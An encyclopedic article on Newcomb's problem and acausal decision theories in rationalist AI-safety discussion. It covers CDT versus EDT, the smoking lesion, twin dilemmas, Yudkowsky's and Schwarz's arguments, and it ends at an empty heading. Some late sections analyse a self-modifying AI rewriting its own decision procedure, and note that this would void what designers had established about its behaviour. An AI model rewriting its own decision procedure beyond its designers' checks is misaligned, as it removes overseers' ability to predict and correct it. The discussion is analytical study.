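# Acausal decision theories and Newcomb-like problems in early rationalist discussion of AI safety

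## Newcomb's problem and the two standard answers

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose when it does not know what will follow from its choice. Most specialists hold that only what an act would cause can count in its favour. In an acausal decision theory, outcomes that the act does not cause can also count in its favour, such as what an accurate predictor of the agent did yesterday or what a copy of the agent is doing in another room.

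From about 2008, writers on the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong developed several theories of this kind. They expected that advanced artificial agents would be able to rewrite themselves, and that other parties would predict, copy and simulate them. They thought the standard theories would serve such agents badly. Much of their argument grew out of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about two boxes that philosophers had by then been disputing for almost forty years.

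### The two boxes

An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000, and the other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the agent's choice, and it put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted one-boxing. The agent knows all this, and the contents of the opaque box are now fixed.

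| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised the problem. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard it in 1963 from a mutual friend, Martin David Kruskal of Princeton, at a cocktail party. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), Nozick called it the most consequential party he had ever attended. He wrote about the problem in his dissertation and then in a 1969 paper, "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice", which introduced it to other philosophers. He returned to it in 1974 and again in a 1993 book, as *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) describes.

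Nozick put no number on the predictor's accuracy, asking the reader only to be almost certain that the forecast would be right. He also closed a loophole by stipulating that the opaque box stays empty if the predictor foresees that the agent will decide by coin toss. On LessWrong the predictor is usually called Omega and is honest as well as accurate. Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem*, a reference page from the same circle of writers, adds rules to keep charity and reputation out of the calculation, so that the only question left is how many dollars the agent should expect to take home. The visible box burns up if the agent leaves it behind, so nobody else can pick it up. Omega adds a dollar's worth of clean electricity to the world economy for every dollar it uses in its games, and it never plays with the same person twice.

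### Two ways to compute an expected utility

The usual way to compare risky acts is by expected utility, which averages how good an act would be in each possible state of the world, weighted by the probability of that state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives a simple example of why these probabilities must be allowed to differ from act to act. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he may as well not study. He has forgotten that studying makes passing more likely. He needs to consider the probability of passing if he studies and, separately, the probability of passing if he does not.

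That little word "if" can bear two readings, and each gives a decision theory. Evidential decision theory (EDT) takes it as ordinary conditional probability, the probability of the state given that the agent performs the act:

EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A and S)

Here A is the act, S runs over the possible states, and u is the utility of doing A in state S. Causal decision theory (CDT) puts in place of P(S | A) the probability that the state would obtain if the agent were to do the act:

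EU(A) = Σ P(A → S) × u(A and S)

The arrow stands for the conditional "if the agent were to do A, then S would hold". The two probabilities differ when an act is evidence of something it does not cause. Similarly, if a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that it will land heads again, though the first toss does not affect the second.

Robert Stalnaker proposed the causal formula in a letter to David Lewis in 1972, with Newcomb's problem in mind. Only an ostrich, he wrote, would count it as a reason for an act that the act changes the evidence while leaving the facts alone. Allan Gibbard and William Harper published the idea in 1978 and named the two quantities. The evidential sum measures an act's "value", in the sense of how welcome the news of it would be; the causal sum measures its "utility", meaning how well it serves the agent's ends. Lewis later arrived at a version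 without conditionals. He let K stand for a full hypothesis about what does and does not depend causally on the agent's present act, and computed

EU(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A and K)

with probabilities for K that do not vary with the act. In ordinary cases, and in Newcomb's problem too, these causal formulas lead to the same choices.

Now put the boxes in. Let p be the predictor's accuracy, the same for one-boxers and two-boxers, and let utility go up in step with dollars. An agent who follows EDT treats its own choice as evidence of the forecast:

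- One-boxing: p × 1,000,000
- Two-boxing: 1,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000,000

When p is 0.99, the expected payoff is $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. One-boxing stays ahead as long as 2p × 1,000,000 exceeds 1,001,000. This requires p to exceed 0.5005, so a predictor barely better than a coin flip is enough. The threshold is one half plus the visible sum divided by twice the hidden sum, so raising the visible sum from $1,000 to $500,000 would raise the threshold to 0.75.

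An agent who follows CDT starts elsewhere. It has some probability q that the opaque box is full, and since its choice has no influence on a forecast already made, q is the same whichever act it considers:

- One-boxing: q × 1,000,000
- Two-boxing: q × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead whatever the value of q, and the predictor's accuracy does not enter the comparison. That accuracy may well affect how much money the agent expects to get, since an agent who knows that it follows CDT should expect the opaque box to be empty, but it gives that agent no reason to take only the opaque box.

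### The dominance argument

The argument for taking both boxes does not require probabilities. The opaque box is already either full or empty. If it is full, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and taking only the opaque box yields $1,000,000. If it is empty, taking both yields $1,000 and taking only the opaque box yields nothing. Taking both therefore yields $1,000 more in either case. One act dominates another when it does better in every state, and it is hard to see how choosing a dominated act could be reasonable.

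But the idle student also used a dominance argument, and his was a bad one. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the standard remedy, which is to require that the states in a decision table be independent of the acts. This doesn't settle whether the argument works in Newcomb's problem, because independence can be probabilistic or causal. Studying raises the probability of passing the exam and also helps to cause it. In Newcomb's problem, the probability that the opaque box contains the money depends on the agent's choice, but the choice doesn't help to cause the money to be there. The dominance argument therefore fails if it requires probabilistic independence, but stands if causal independence is enough.

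Nozick had noticed this. *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, the 1974 *Scientific American* column in which Martin Gardner published Nozick's comments on readers' letters, gives a second table for the same decision. Its states are "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", which are probabilistically independent of what the agent does.

| | Predictor is right | Predictor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
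| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Neither row is better in every state, so dominance does not apply. Many of Gardner's correspondents proposed using dominance where the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, and otherwise maximising expected utility with conditional probabilities. Nozick replied that he had stated and rejected this rule in his original paper, because it gives badly wrong answers in cases of inherited disease.

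In other letters, some readers accused two-boxers of trying to outwit the predictor. Nozick thought this unfair, because the two-boxer expects to get only $1,000 and still thinks taking both boxes is right. (The retort that one-boxers end up rich, known as "why ain'cha rich", has its own long history.) Mohan Kalelkar, a physicist, suggested that the box might be neither full nor empty until someone opens it, like an electron that has passed through no particular slit. Nozick asked him to imagine that the far side of the box is glass and that someone has been looking through it for a week. The choice seems to be the same, yet nobody could say that the contents are unsettled. William Bamberger, an economist, came closest to explaining where one-boxers go wrong. He argued that they compare the average winnings of people who take one box and people who take two, when an individual should compare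 what he or she would get from each act. Nozick agreed that this was the issue but did not think the remark settled it, because the two sides disagree about which probabilities give an individual's payoffs.

Some philosophers who are unsure what to choose when the predictor is 99% accurate become confident in one-boxing when it cannot err, because the only possible results then seem to be a million dollars or a thousand. Causal decision theorists reply, in an argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Howard Sobel, that a one-boxer facing a perfect predictor is certain to get the million but would still have got $1,000 more by taking both boxes. This reply works only if we may suppose that the agent chose differently while the prediction stayed the same, which the problem rules out when the predictor is infallible. How far we may suppose such impossible things became a central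 concern for the later acausal theories.

### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

Medical cases count against EDT in the way that Newcomb's problem counts against CDT. In Nozick's example, as he retold it for Gardner, a man does not know which of two men was his father. Only one of them carried a dominant gene that kills its bearers in their middle thirties and also inclines them towards scholarship. The son would somewhat prefer graduate school to professional baseball, but he chooses baseball in order to live longer, because becoming a scholar would be a sign that he has the gene. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", and few readers will disagree, since the son's choice cannot change who his father was.

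Later writers mostly use a version about tobacco. In the late 1950s the statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that smoking might not cause lung cancer and that a common cause might explain both. He was wrong about tobacco, but the smoking lesion problem uses the same structure. Suppose a lesion, present from birth, tends to cause both smoking and cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. An agent who would enjoy smoking is deciding whether to start.

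Suppose the pleasure of smoking is worth 1,000 and cancer is worth −1,000,000, and that 80% of smokers and 20% of abstainers get cancer. With conditional probabilities, smoking has an expected value of 1,000 − 800,000 = −799,000 and abstaining has one of −200,000, so a follower of EDT abstains. With causal probabilities, the chance of cancer is the same either way, so smoking is better by 1,000 and a follower of CDT smokes. Most people side with CDT here. Abstaining would deprive the agent of a harmless pleasure in exchange for better news about a lesion the agent already has or lacks. Lewis said that EDT amounts to "an irrational policy of managing the news".

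Defenders of EDT have a reply, the tickle defence. The lesion must produce smoking somehow, and the natural way is through desire: people with the lesion feel a craving, the "tickle". An agent who notices the craving has already had the bad news. Once it takes the craving into account, going on to smoke tells it nothing more about the lesion:

P(lesion | craving and smoking) = P(lesion | craving and not smoking)

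Suppose the craving alone puts the chance of cancer at 80%. Then smoking has an expected value of −799,000 and abstaining −800,000, so the follower of EDT smokes, by the same margin of 1,000 as the follower of CDT. The correlation between smoking and cancer is real among people in general, but this agent also knows that it has the craving, which the population statistics don't account for. Nozick partly noticed this in his first paper, where he conceded that the son's preference for the academic life should be as strong a sign of the gene as his choice of it.

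The defence works only if the agent can tell what it wants and how strongly. If the lesion acts without the agent noticing, or interferes between deciding and acting, the act may still provide new evidence of the lesion, and the objection to EDT returns, though one may then doubt whether the agent is really deciding anything. The defence also creates a problem for anyone who favours EDT because it leads to one-boxing. Newcomb's predictor must also base its forecast on something about the agent. If the agent could observe that same thing in itself, its choice would give it no further evidence about what is in the box, and EDT would lead it to take both. To defend one-boxing, a supporter of EDT must hold that the choice is better evidence of the forecast than anything the agent can learn by introspection beforehand. That is plausible when the predictor has worked through the agent's whole deliberation,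 and less so when it has only noted some trait.

Nozick cautioned that comparing a hard case to an easy one is not enough to settle the hard one, because whatever makes one hard and the other easy may also be a reason to decide them differently. Someone who uses the disease case to argue for taking two boxes must therefore explain why Newcomb's problem seems so much less clear. Horwich similarly argued in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem* that intuitions about familiar decisions cannot settle whether causal or evidential theory is correct. The later acausal theories are largely attempts to justify both taking one box and smoking, and to explain how the two cases differ.

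### The prisoner's dilemma against a twin

The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known problem in game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Two players who cannot communicate each choose to cooperate or defect. In each cell of the table below, the first amount goes to the player whose choices label the rows.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $5, $5 | $0, $10 |
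| Defect | $10, $0 | $1, $1 |

Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. If the other cooperates, defecting earns $10 instead of $5, and if the other defects, it earns $1 instead of nothing. Defection therefore dominates for both players, but if both defect, they get $1 each when they could have had $5 each by cooperating.

Now suppose the other player is the agent's exact psychological twin, who faces the same table and reasons in the same way, and both players know this. An agent who follows EDT treats its own choice as conclusive evidence of the twin's, so it expects $5 from cooperating and $1 from defecting, and it cooperates. An agent who follows CDT reasons that its choice cannot affect the twin's, since the twin is in another room. If c is the probability that the twin cooperates, cooperating is worth 5c and defecting is worth 10c + (1 − c), which is 1 + 4c more.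 The agent therefore defects, as does its twin, and each gets $1.

If the twins are not perfectly alike, and the other player makes the same choice with probability r, whichever choice that is, then cooperating is worth 5r and defecting is worth r + 10 × (1 − r). EDT therefore recommends cooperating only when r is above 5/7, or about 0.71. This threshold is much higher than the 0.5005 in Newcomb's problem because the temptation to defect is large compared with what mutual cooperation would bring.

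Gibbard and Harper, and Lewis in a 1979 paper, pointed out that each twin in the Prisoner's Dilemma faces a Newcomb problem. Like the full box, the other twin's cooperation is very good for the agent, and the agent's own cooperation is a sign of it but does not produce it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as the essential feature of all Newcomb problems: an inferior act is correlated with a good state that it does not promote. Writers on LessWrong use "Newcomb-like problems" for decisions where some outcome depends on a prediction, a copy or a correlate of the agent's choice, and not only on the effects of the act. The twin case makes these problems harder to dismiss as fantasies about superhuman predictors, because people who think somewhat alike do face such dilemmas, and two copies of one computer program, given the same inputs, would be twins in the strict sense.

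### How philosophers divide

Nozick reported that nearly everyone he asked found the answer obvious, but that they split almost evenly over what it was. Readers of *Scientific American* leaned towards one box. Of the first 148 letters that Gardner received, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both; the rest recommended some form of cheating or declared the set-up impossible. People who write to magazines are not a representative sample, but their preference for one box is a useful comparison with the figures for professionals.

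The best of those come from *PhilPapers' Survey Results*, based on a questionnaire that 1,785 academic philosophers completed in October and November 2020. PhilPapers, which runs a large index of philosophical writing, has described it as its most recent survey of the profession. Of the 1,071 respondents who answered the question on Newcomb's problem, 39% accepted or leaned towards two boxes and 31% towards one, while about 31% gave some other response, such as being undecided. The other 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough, a higher number than for any of the other 39 main questions. Among the 48 who had an opinion and listed decision theory as a specialism, 73% favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one.

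Philosophers' views on the problem seem to have changed little. In the first PhilPapers survey, in 2009, two-boxers outnumbered one-boxers by roughly three to two among the faculty sampled, and the ratio was about the same in comparable departments in 2020. Specialists' preference for two-boxing is more informative, and it is some evidence against the acausal theories. It is hard to say how strong that evidence is. People may come to accept two-boxing after thinking the problem through, or those who find causal reasoning compelling may be more likely to go into decision theory, and a survey taken at one moment cannot distinguish these explanations.

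### Where the rationalist discussion began

Most of the writers who took up the problem around 2008 worked outside academic philosophy, and most took one box. Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors of reasoning, began in 2006 and was written mainly by the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on artificial intelligence. Yudkowsky's posts there became the initial material for LessWrong, a community site that opened in 2009, where Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, proposed his own theory. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit he had helped found in 2000. By then it was studying how to make smarter-than-human machines safe, and in 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. These writers named several precursors. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist,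 had argued in *Scientific American* in 1983 that players who know they reason alike should cooperate, which he called superrationality. The philosopher David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), had defended keeping to a cooperative disposition even when breaking it would bring a greater benefit. The closest precursor was Gary Drescher, a computer scientist whose *Good and Real* (2006) argued that in a deterministic universe an agent can sensibly act for the sake of something its act does not cause, and should therefore take only the opaque box. Drescher later joined the discussion on LessWrong.

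## The case against causal decision theory from winning and from self-modification

The rationalist case against causal decision theory (CDT) took shape in Eliezer Yudkowsky's January 2008 Overcoming Bias post, *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*. Yudkowsky argued that CDT is wrong because people who reject its advice in Newcomb's problem leave with far more money. He also argued that it is unstable, because a machine that followed CDT and could edit its own program would edit itself to stop following it. He wrote that he had worked out a replacement theory but was too slow a writer to publish it, and he conceded that the post was not a decisive criticism.

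### The argument from winning

In Yudkowsky's version of Newcomb's problem, Omega has already played a hundred games. Everyone who took both boxes found the opaque one empty, and everyone who took only the opaque box found a million dollars in it. A one-boxer can therefore taunt a two-boxer, "If you're so rational, why ain'cha rich?" Philosophers know the argument by this taunt, and it has four premises.

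1. A rational agent chooses so as to get as much as it can of what it values.
2. In Newcomb's problem, agents who take one box end up with $1,000,000 and agents who take both end up with $1,000.
3. Omega responds to what an agent chooses and to nothing else about it, so the million is open to anyone who will choose accordingly.
4. A rational agent never envies another agent's mere choice, because it could have made the same choice.

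If all four premises are true, taking one box is rational and a theory that recommends taking both is mistaken. Nobody disputes the figures in the second premise.

Yudkowsky summed up the premise about getting what one values in the slogan "rational agents should WIN", where winning could include other people's happiness or the state of the world in a million years. Most causal decision theorists would agree, but would add that taking both boxes is how to win, since it brings in $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains. Yudkowsky went further and proposed to start from the agents who leave with the most money, work out what kind of agents they are, and base the meaning of "reasonable" on that. On this view, an argument for two-boxing must contain a mistake if the people who accept it reliably end up poorer.

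Two-boxers, taunted for ending up poorer, have long complained that the game is rigged. Gibbard and Harper argued in 1978 that if a good predictor rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich, and we can't infer from this who was rational. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), which sets out his replacement for causal decision theory, restates the complaint with a superintelligence that pays a million dollars to anyone who believes the sky is green. Someone who could acquire that belief at will might do so for the money, but the belief would still be false.

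Yudkowsky replies, in both the post and the paper, that Omega pays anyone it expects to take one box, whether they get there by a theorem, a hunch or a superstition. It would be unfair to pay people for carrying a certain gene, or to pay only those who list their options in English and pick the last in alphabetical order, while giving nothing to someone who picked the same option for a different reason. But the two-boxer has no disadvantage like a missing gene. She could have taken one box, and if she envies those who did, Yudkowsky's advice is "Just do the act you envy."

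He also raised the stakes. Suppose your daughter has a disease that kills 90% of patients, the visible box holds a serum with a 20% chance of curing her, and the opaque box may hold one with a 95% chance. He asked whether you would still take both. The example makes it harder to defend a choice just by calling it "reasonable", but it isn't evidence for either side, because a parent who accepts CDT takes both for the daughter's sake, believing, perhaps mistakenly, that leaving a serum behind can only lower her chances.

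### Rachel's reply to Irene

The best-known defence of the two-boxer is in the philosopher James Joyce's *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), and Yudkowsky quoted it at length. In Joyce's version of Newcomb's problem, a psychologist has put $1,000,000 in a person's bank account if he predicted that she would refuse an offer of $1,000. Irene refuses and is a millionaire, while Rachel, a causal decision theorist, accepts and has $1,000.

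| | Refuse the $1,000 | Take the $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Irene, whose account is full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Rachel, whose account is empty | $0 | $1,000 |

When Irene asks why she isn't rich, Rachel replies that she knew she was the type who takes the money and that the psychologist knew it too, so the $1,000 was the most she could get. She admits that she would have been better off as Irene's type. But she says that wishing to be that type is wishing for Irene's options, the top row of the table, and doesn't commit her to approving of Irene's choice. If Rachel had those options, she would take the extra $1,000, and she thinks Irene should have taken it.

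Yudkowsky answers that Irene has the top row only because of her choice. Whether this works depends on what counts as part of a choice. The psychologist filled Irene's account because he predicted that she would refuse, and he must have based that prediction on some earlier fact about her. If his predictions always match people's choices, it seems fair to treat the prediction as part of the choice. But if he errs once in a hundred cases, someone he expects to refuse may accept. That person is the most enviable, and Rachel would much rather be that person than Irene.

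So the rule against envying choices is plausible when an agent could have got another agent's result by making the same choice. Rachel denies that this is true of her, because she thinks that if she had refused on the day, she would have gone home with nothing. To refute her, Yudkowsky needs an account of "what would have happened if" on which she would have gone home with a million. The 2008 post does not supply one, and timeless decision theory (TDT) was his attempt to do so.

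### Which problems are a fair test

Getting rich is not enough to make an agent rational, as an example from Yudkowsky shows. A superintelligence offers a parent two boxes, A with $1,000 in it and B with $2,000. It will kill the parent's three-year-old daughter unless the parent chooses a box by alphabetical order. Choosing A to save the girl doesn't count, because the superintelligence monitors the reasoning as well as the result. In a milder version, box A holds a million dollars if and only if a predictor expects the agent to choose alphabetically. People who choose this way do better at the game than people who weigh consequences, but that doesn't make alphabetical order a good way to make decisions in general.

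He therefore restricted the contest to what he called decision-determined problems, in which all agents who make the same decision receive the same payoff, whatever algorithm they used. The Alphabetical Box fails this condition, but he argued that Newcomb's problem satisfies it. He also counted a loss against an agent's rationality only if it was systematic and foreseeable. Somebody wins the lottery every week, but buying the ticket was still a poor decision. By these standards, followers of CDT do badly in Newcomb's problem, because they lose regularly, they know beforehand that they will, and the predictor does not penalize them for their way of thinking.

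Medical cases make it harder to say which losses count. Yudkowsky replaced the smoking lesion with a story about chewing gum, because smoking does cause cancer. In his story, a gene called CGTA makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and inclined to chew gum, but chewing gum gives some protection against the abscesses.

| | Chews gum | Does not chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 89% die | 99% die |
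| Lacks the gene | 8% die | 11% die |

Suppose nine in ten chewers carry the gene and only one in ten abstainers does. Then about 81% of chewers die, against about 20% of abstainers, and an abstainer could ask a chewer "why ain'cha alive?" Yudkowsky agrees with the causal theorists that one should chew, because the gene gives people different odds of dying before they decide anything. A chewer may wish for different genes without wishing to make decisions differently.

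A causal theorist would say the same about the boxes, whose contents also differ from person to person before anyone decides. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz made this argument in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He had refereed a paper by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on functional decision theory (FDT), the successor to TDT, and published his criticisms after the journal rejected it. Yudkowsky and Soares claimed that FDT does at least as well as its rivals whenever the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves, or would behave, in the dilemma.

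Schwarz asked what "depends" means here. If it means that the act is evidence of the outcome, followers of EDT will often do better than followers of FDT. If it concerns what would happen if the agent acted otherwise, a causal theorist will reply that Newcomb's problem is not fair, because the payoff also depends on the contents of the opaque box, which the agent can't control. Schwarz could vaguely see a reading on which FDT wins many "fair" problems, but he thought it was tailored to FDT.

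One version of the test avoids most of the worry that the restriction is circular. An experimenter installs randomly chosen decision procedures in a thousand robots, and Omega then examines them. The robots that received a one-boxing procedure end up richer. The experimenter also does this with robots that may carry something like the gum gene. Random installation breaks the link between gene and procedure, so the gum-chewing robots live longer. One can get both of Yudkowsky's preferred answers this way without first deciding how a choice bears on an earlier prediction.

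But the experiment ranks procedures for someone who is about to install one. A causal theorist can accept all its figures, and would install the one-boxing procedure too, but can still ask what a particular robot ought to do once the box in front of it is full or empty. The fair-problem test doesn't beg the question when it is used to compare designs, but it does when it is used to settle which act is rational, because that use assumes that the best procedure to have is also the right one to act on.

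### How to keep score

Whether one-boxers even do better depends on how one groups the results. Schwarz uses a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, so the agent can see whether the million is there. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, and a thousand committed one-boxers and a thousand committed two-boxers play.

| | Million present | Million absent | Average winnings |
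|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 990 people get $1,000,000 | 10 people get $0 | $990,000 |
| Two-boxers | 10 people get $1,001,000 | 990 people get $1,000 | $11,000 |

One-boxers get far more on average. But among people who see a million dollars, those who take both boxes get $1,000 more than those who take one, and the same is true among people who see an empty box. Schwarz thinks it is more appropriate to compare people who face the same choice, however they came to face it, and by that measure followers of CDT do better.

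A reader objected in a comment on Schwarz's essay that a perfect predictor would never leave a two-boxer in front of a full box, so this comparison includes people who could not exist. Schwarz answered that he had fallible predictors in mind. With a fallible but good predictor, such people are rare but do exist. He granted that, averaged over a population, purely selfish followers of FDT often do better than purely selfish followers of CDT, and he admitted that he could not prove that his own way of scoring the theories was right. The argument from winning seems unable to settle the dispute, because both sides accept the table and disagree about which comparison in it matters to a person who has to choose.

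Schwarz also doubted that FDT would always win on the population measure. Someone might set out to punish its followers, though that would be no fairer a test than the Alphabetical Box. In his other example, which is harder to dismiss, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, and has reason to think that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man might well never have been born, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So a follower of FDT in his position has children and is miserable, while a follower of CDT stays childless and lives better. The payoff here depends on the father's decision as well as the son's. That could be grounds for an objection, but defenders of FDT count the prisoner's dilemma against a twin in their favour, and the payoff there depends on the twin's decision too.

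Schwarz also suggested changing what agents care about and leaving CDT alone. In the twin case, a player who cares as much about her twin's payoff as about her own never does worse by cooperating and sometimes does better, so CDT leads her to cooperate. Evolution may have done something similar with humans. An agent with these concerns would still take both boxes from Omega, but Schwarz thinks such situations practically never arise in a world like ours. They may be less rare for the machines Yudkowsky and his colleagues had in mind, whose programs others might read.

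### The argument from self-modification

Causal decision theorists agree that anyone who can bind herself to take only the opaque box before Omega examines her should do so, because binding herself then causes Omega to fill it. People find this hard to do reliably, but a program with access to its own source code can do it by changing a few lines. Yudkowsky therefore argued in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* that an AI that takes both boxes will change itself into one that takes only the opaque box if it considers in advance that it might face such a problem. If it doesn't know which problem of this sort is coming, it will want a disposition that does well on them in general.

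Decision theorists had long discussed a similar fault, dynamic inconsistency, in which an agent makes a plan and then prefers to abandon it when the time comes. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew that the Sirens would change what he wanted. Causal theorists reply that, unlike Ulysses, a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000 throughout, and binds itself early only because a later decision would not affect the predictor.

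Schwarz describes a case in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* that is harder to explain away. An agent takes one or two boxes in a small Newcomb game, where the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor predicted one-boxing and the other box adds nothing. The agent then bets on whether the prediction was accurate. Betting that it was accurate wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

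| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet on accuracy | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet on error | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet on accuracy | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet on error | $175 | −$25 |

After choosing its boxes, an agent who trusts the predictor will bet that the prediction was accurate. Following CDT one step at a time therefore appears to lead to one of the two plans that include that bet. Yet whatever was predicted, taking two boxes and betting on error pays $50 more than taking one box and betting on accuracy, and taking one box and betting on error pays $50 more than taking two boxes and betting on accuracy. If the agent could settle both choices at once, causal reasoning would rule out the plan it carries out when it chooses one step at a time. The example doesn't show whether the fault lies in the step-by-step reasoning or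 in the reasoning about whole plans. Against a predictor who is right 99% of the time, people who take one box and bet on accuracy average $123, more than those who follow any other plan.

Yudkowsky relied mainly on a broader idea, reflective consistency. A decision procedure is reflectively inconsistent if an agent using it wishes she had a different one. CDT is reflectively inconsistent in Newcomb's problem because an agent who follows it would prefer, for causal reasons, to be a one-boxer when Omega arrives. An agent could avoid this inconsistency only by placing an enormous value on its present way of thinking. Yudkowsky imagined an agent so proud of its reasoning that it would turn down the million dollars, and he called its consistency trivial.

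EDT fails as well. In a case he named Newcomb's Soda, experimenters give each subject one of two sodas at random. The first creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream and the second for vanilla. Subjects who drank the first soda will receive $1,000,000, and anyone who eats vanilla ice cream gets an extra $1,000. The choice of ice cream matches the soda 90% of the time. When choosing an ice cream, an EDT agent picks chocolate because it expects $900,000 from eating chocolate and $101,000 from eating vanilla. Before drinking the soda, the same agent would rather commit to vanilla, because it expects $501,000 from that commitment and $500,000 from committing to chocolate.

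Yudkowsky used precommitment to answer Nozick's question of what distinguishes Newcomb's problem from the disease cases. A follower of CDT has reason to precommit to one-boxing, but not to avoiding gum. He tried the box and soda problems on four friends who had not seen them before. The three one-boxers all settled on vanilla, though one first said chocolate. He noted that the sample was tiny, but the answers at least show that people who take one box need not be reasoning as EDT prescribes.

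### Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday

It matters a good deal how a follower of CDT would rewrite itself. Suppose Omega, whose forecasts are always right, scans the agent on Monday and fills the boxes for a game on Thursday. On Tuesday the agent can rewrite its own code without penalty. On Wednesday Omega scans it again and fills the boxes for a second game on Friday.

On Tuesday, Monday's scan is already in the past. Let m be the probability, in the agent's view, that Thursday's opaque box is full. Nothing that the agent writes on Tuesday can cause m to change, but what it writes will cause Omega to fill Friday's box or leave it empty. CDT therefore assigns these values to the four programs it could write:

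| Program written on Tuesday | Thursday's game | Friday's game |
|---|---|---|
| One box in both games | m × $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes on Thursday, one on Friday | m × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| One box on Thursday, both on Friday | m × $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Both boxes in both games | m × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | $1,000 |

Whatever m is, the best program takes both boxes on Thursday and one on Friday. This program is worth $1,000 more than one that always takes one box, so the agent has a motive to write the exception into its new code. Omega predicted this on Monday and left Thursday's box empty. The agent collects $1,000 on Thursday and $1,000,000 on Friday. That is more than the $2,000 it would have won without rewriting itself, but less than the $2,000,000 won by an agent that took one box in both games from the start.

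Writers on LessWrong call the new program Son of CDT. Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes the moment when CDT wrote such an agent's code as having a "magical significance" for the agent. The dates matter only because they affect what the rewrite can influence. If on Wednesday Omega consulted only a copy it had made on Monday, Tuesday's rewrite would have no effect on Friday's box either, and the new program would take both boxes in that game too.

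This is why Yudkowsky claimed, in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (August 2009), that CDT with the power of self-modification turns into "a crippled and inelegant form of TDT". A TDT agent chooses as though it sets the output of its computation wherever that computation runs, including in Omega's model of it, so it takes one box whatever the date of the scan. The rewritten program is crippled because it does the same only for predictions that its rewriting influenced. It is inelegant because it plays two identical games differently depending on an event that has nothing to do with the money in them. Yudkowsky said he was leaving the demonstration out of his short summary, but the example above supports the claim.

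He thought reflective consistency a strong requirement for a self-modifying AI. A better decision procedure would get an agent the same results without the effort of repeatedly binding its future self. Self-modification also raises a safety worry, because if a machine replaces its decision procedure, whatever its designers established about its behaviour applies to a program that is no longer running. Nate Soares, in *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*, claimed that any sufficiently powerful intelligence built to use CDT would soon modify itself to stop using it. The Tuesday calculation supports his claim for a machine that expects to meet predictors and can easily rewrite itself, but it gives a machine without such expectations no reason to change.

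### From a good disposition to a rational act

Even if a follower of CDT would make itself a one-boxer before Wednesday's scan, causal theorists deny that this makes taking one box on Friday rational. Rewriting its code on Tuesday causes the box to be filled, but by Friday, taking only one box just leaves $1,000 behind. In their view, it can be rational to make oneself do something irrational later, just as it can be rational to accept a million dollars to believe that the sky is green.

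The Alphabetical Box shows that the inference is not valid in general. A parent who could rewrite her own mind should make herself choose alphabetically for that one occasion, and Yudkowsky would think poorly of a decision procedure that did not allow this. But he did not conclude that choosing alphabetically is a rational way to decide. To infer that an act is rational from the fact that an agent should make herself disposed to do it, he had to add that the problem is decision-determined. The argument from self-modification therefore depends on the same disputed idea of fairness as the argument from winning.

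The argument also leads only from CDT to Son of CDT. If an act is rational whenever the agent would have chosen to become disposed to it, then taking both boxes on Thursday is rational, because on Tuesday the follower of CDT compared every available program and preferred the one that does so. To reach a theory that takes one box on Thursday as well, one has to ask what the agent would have chosen before Monday, or before any prediction at all. A causal theorist may fairly reply that the agent never had that choice.

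CDT still faces a serious difficulty as a design. By its own standard, it should be replaced, in a problem where the predictor does not reward or penalize the agent for how it thinks. An engineer deciding on Tuesday what to build can hardly ignore this, though it may not move someone who wants to know which act is right on Friday.

### When an agent would keep its own decision procedure

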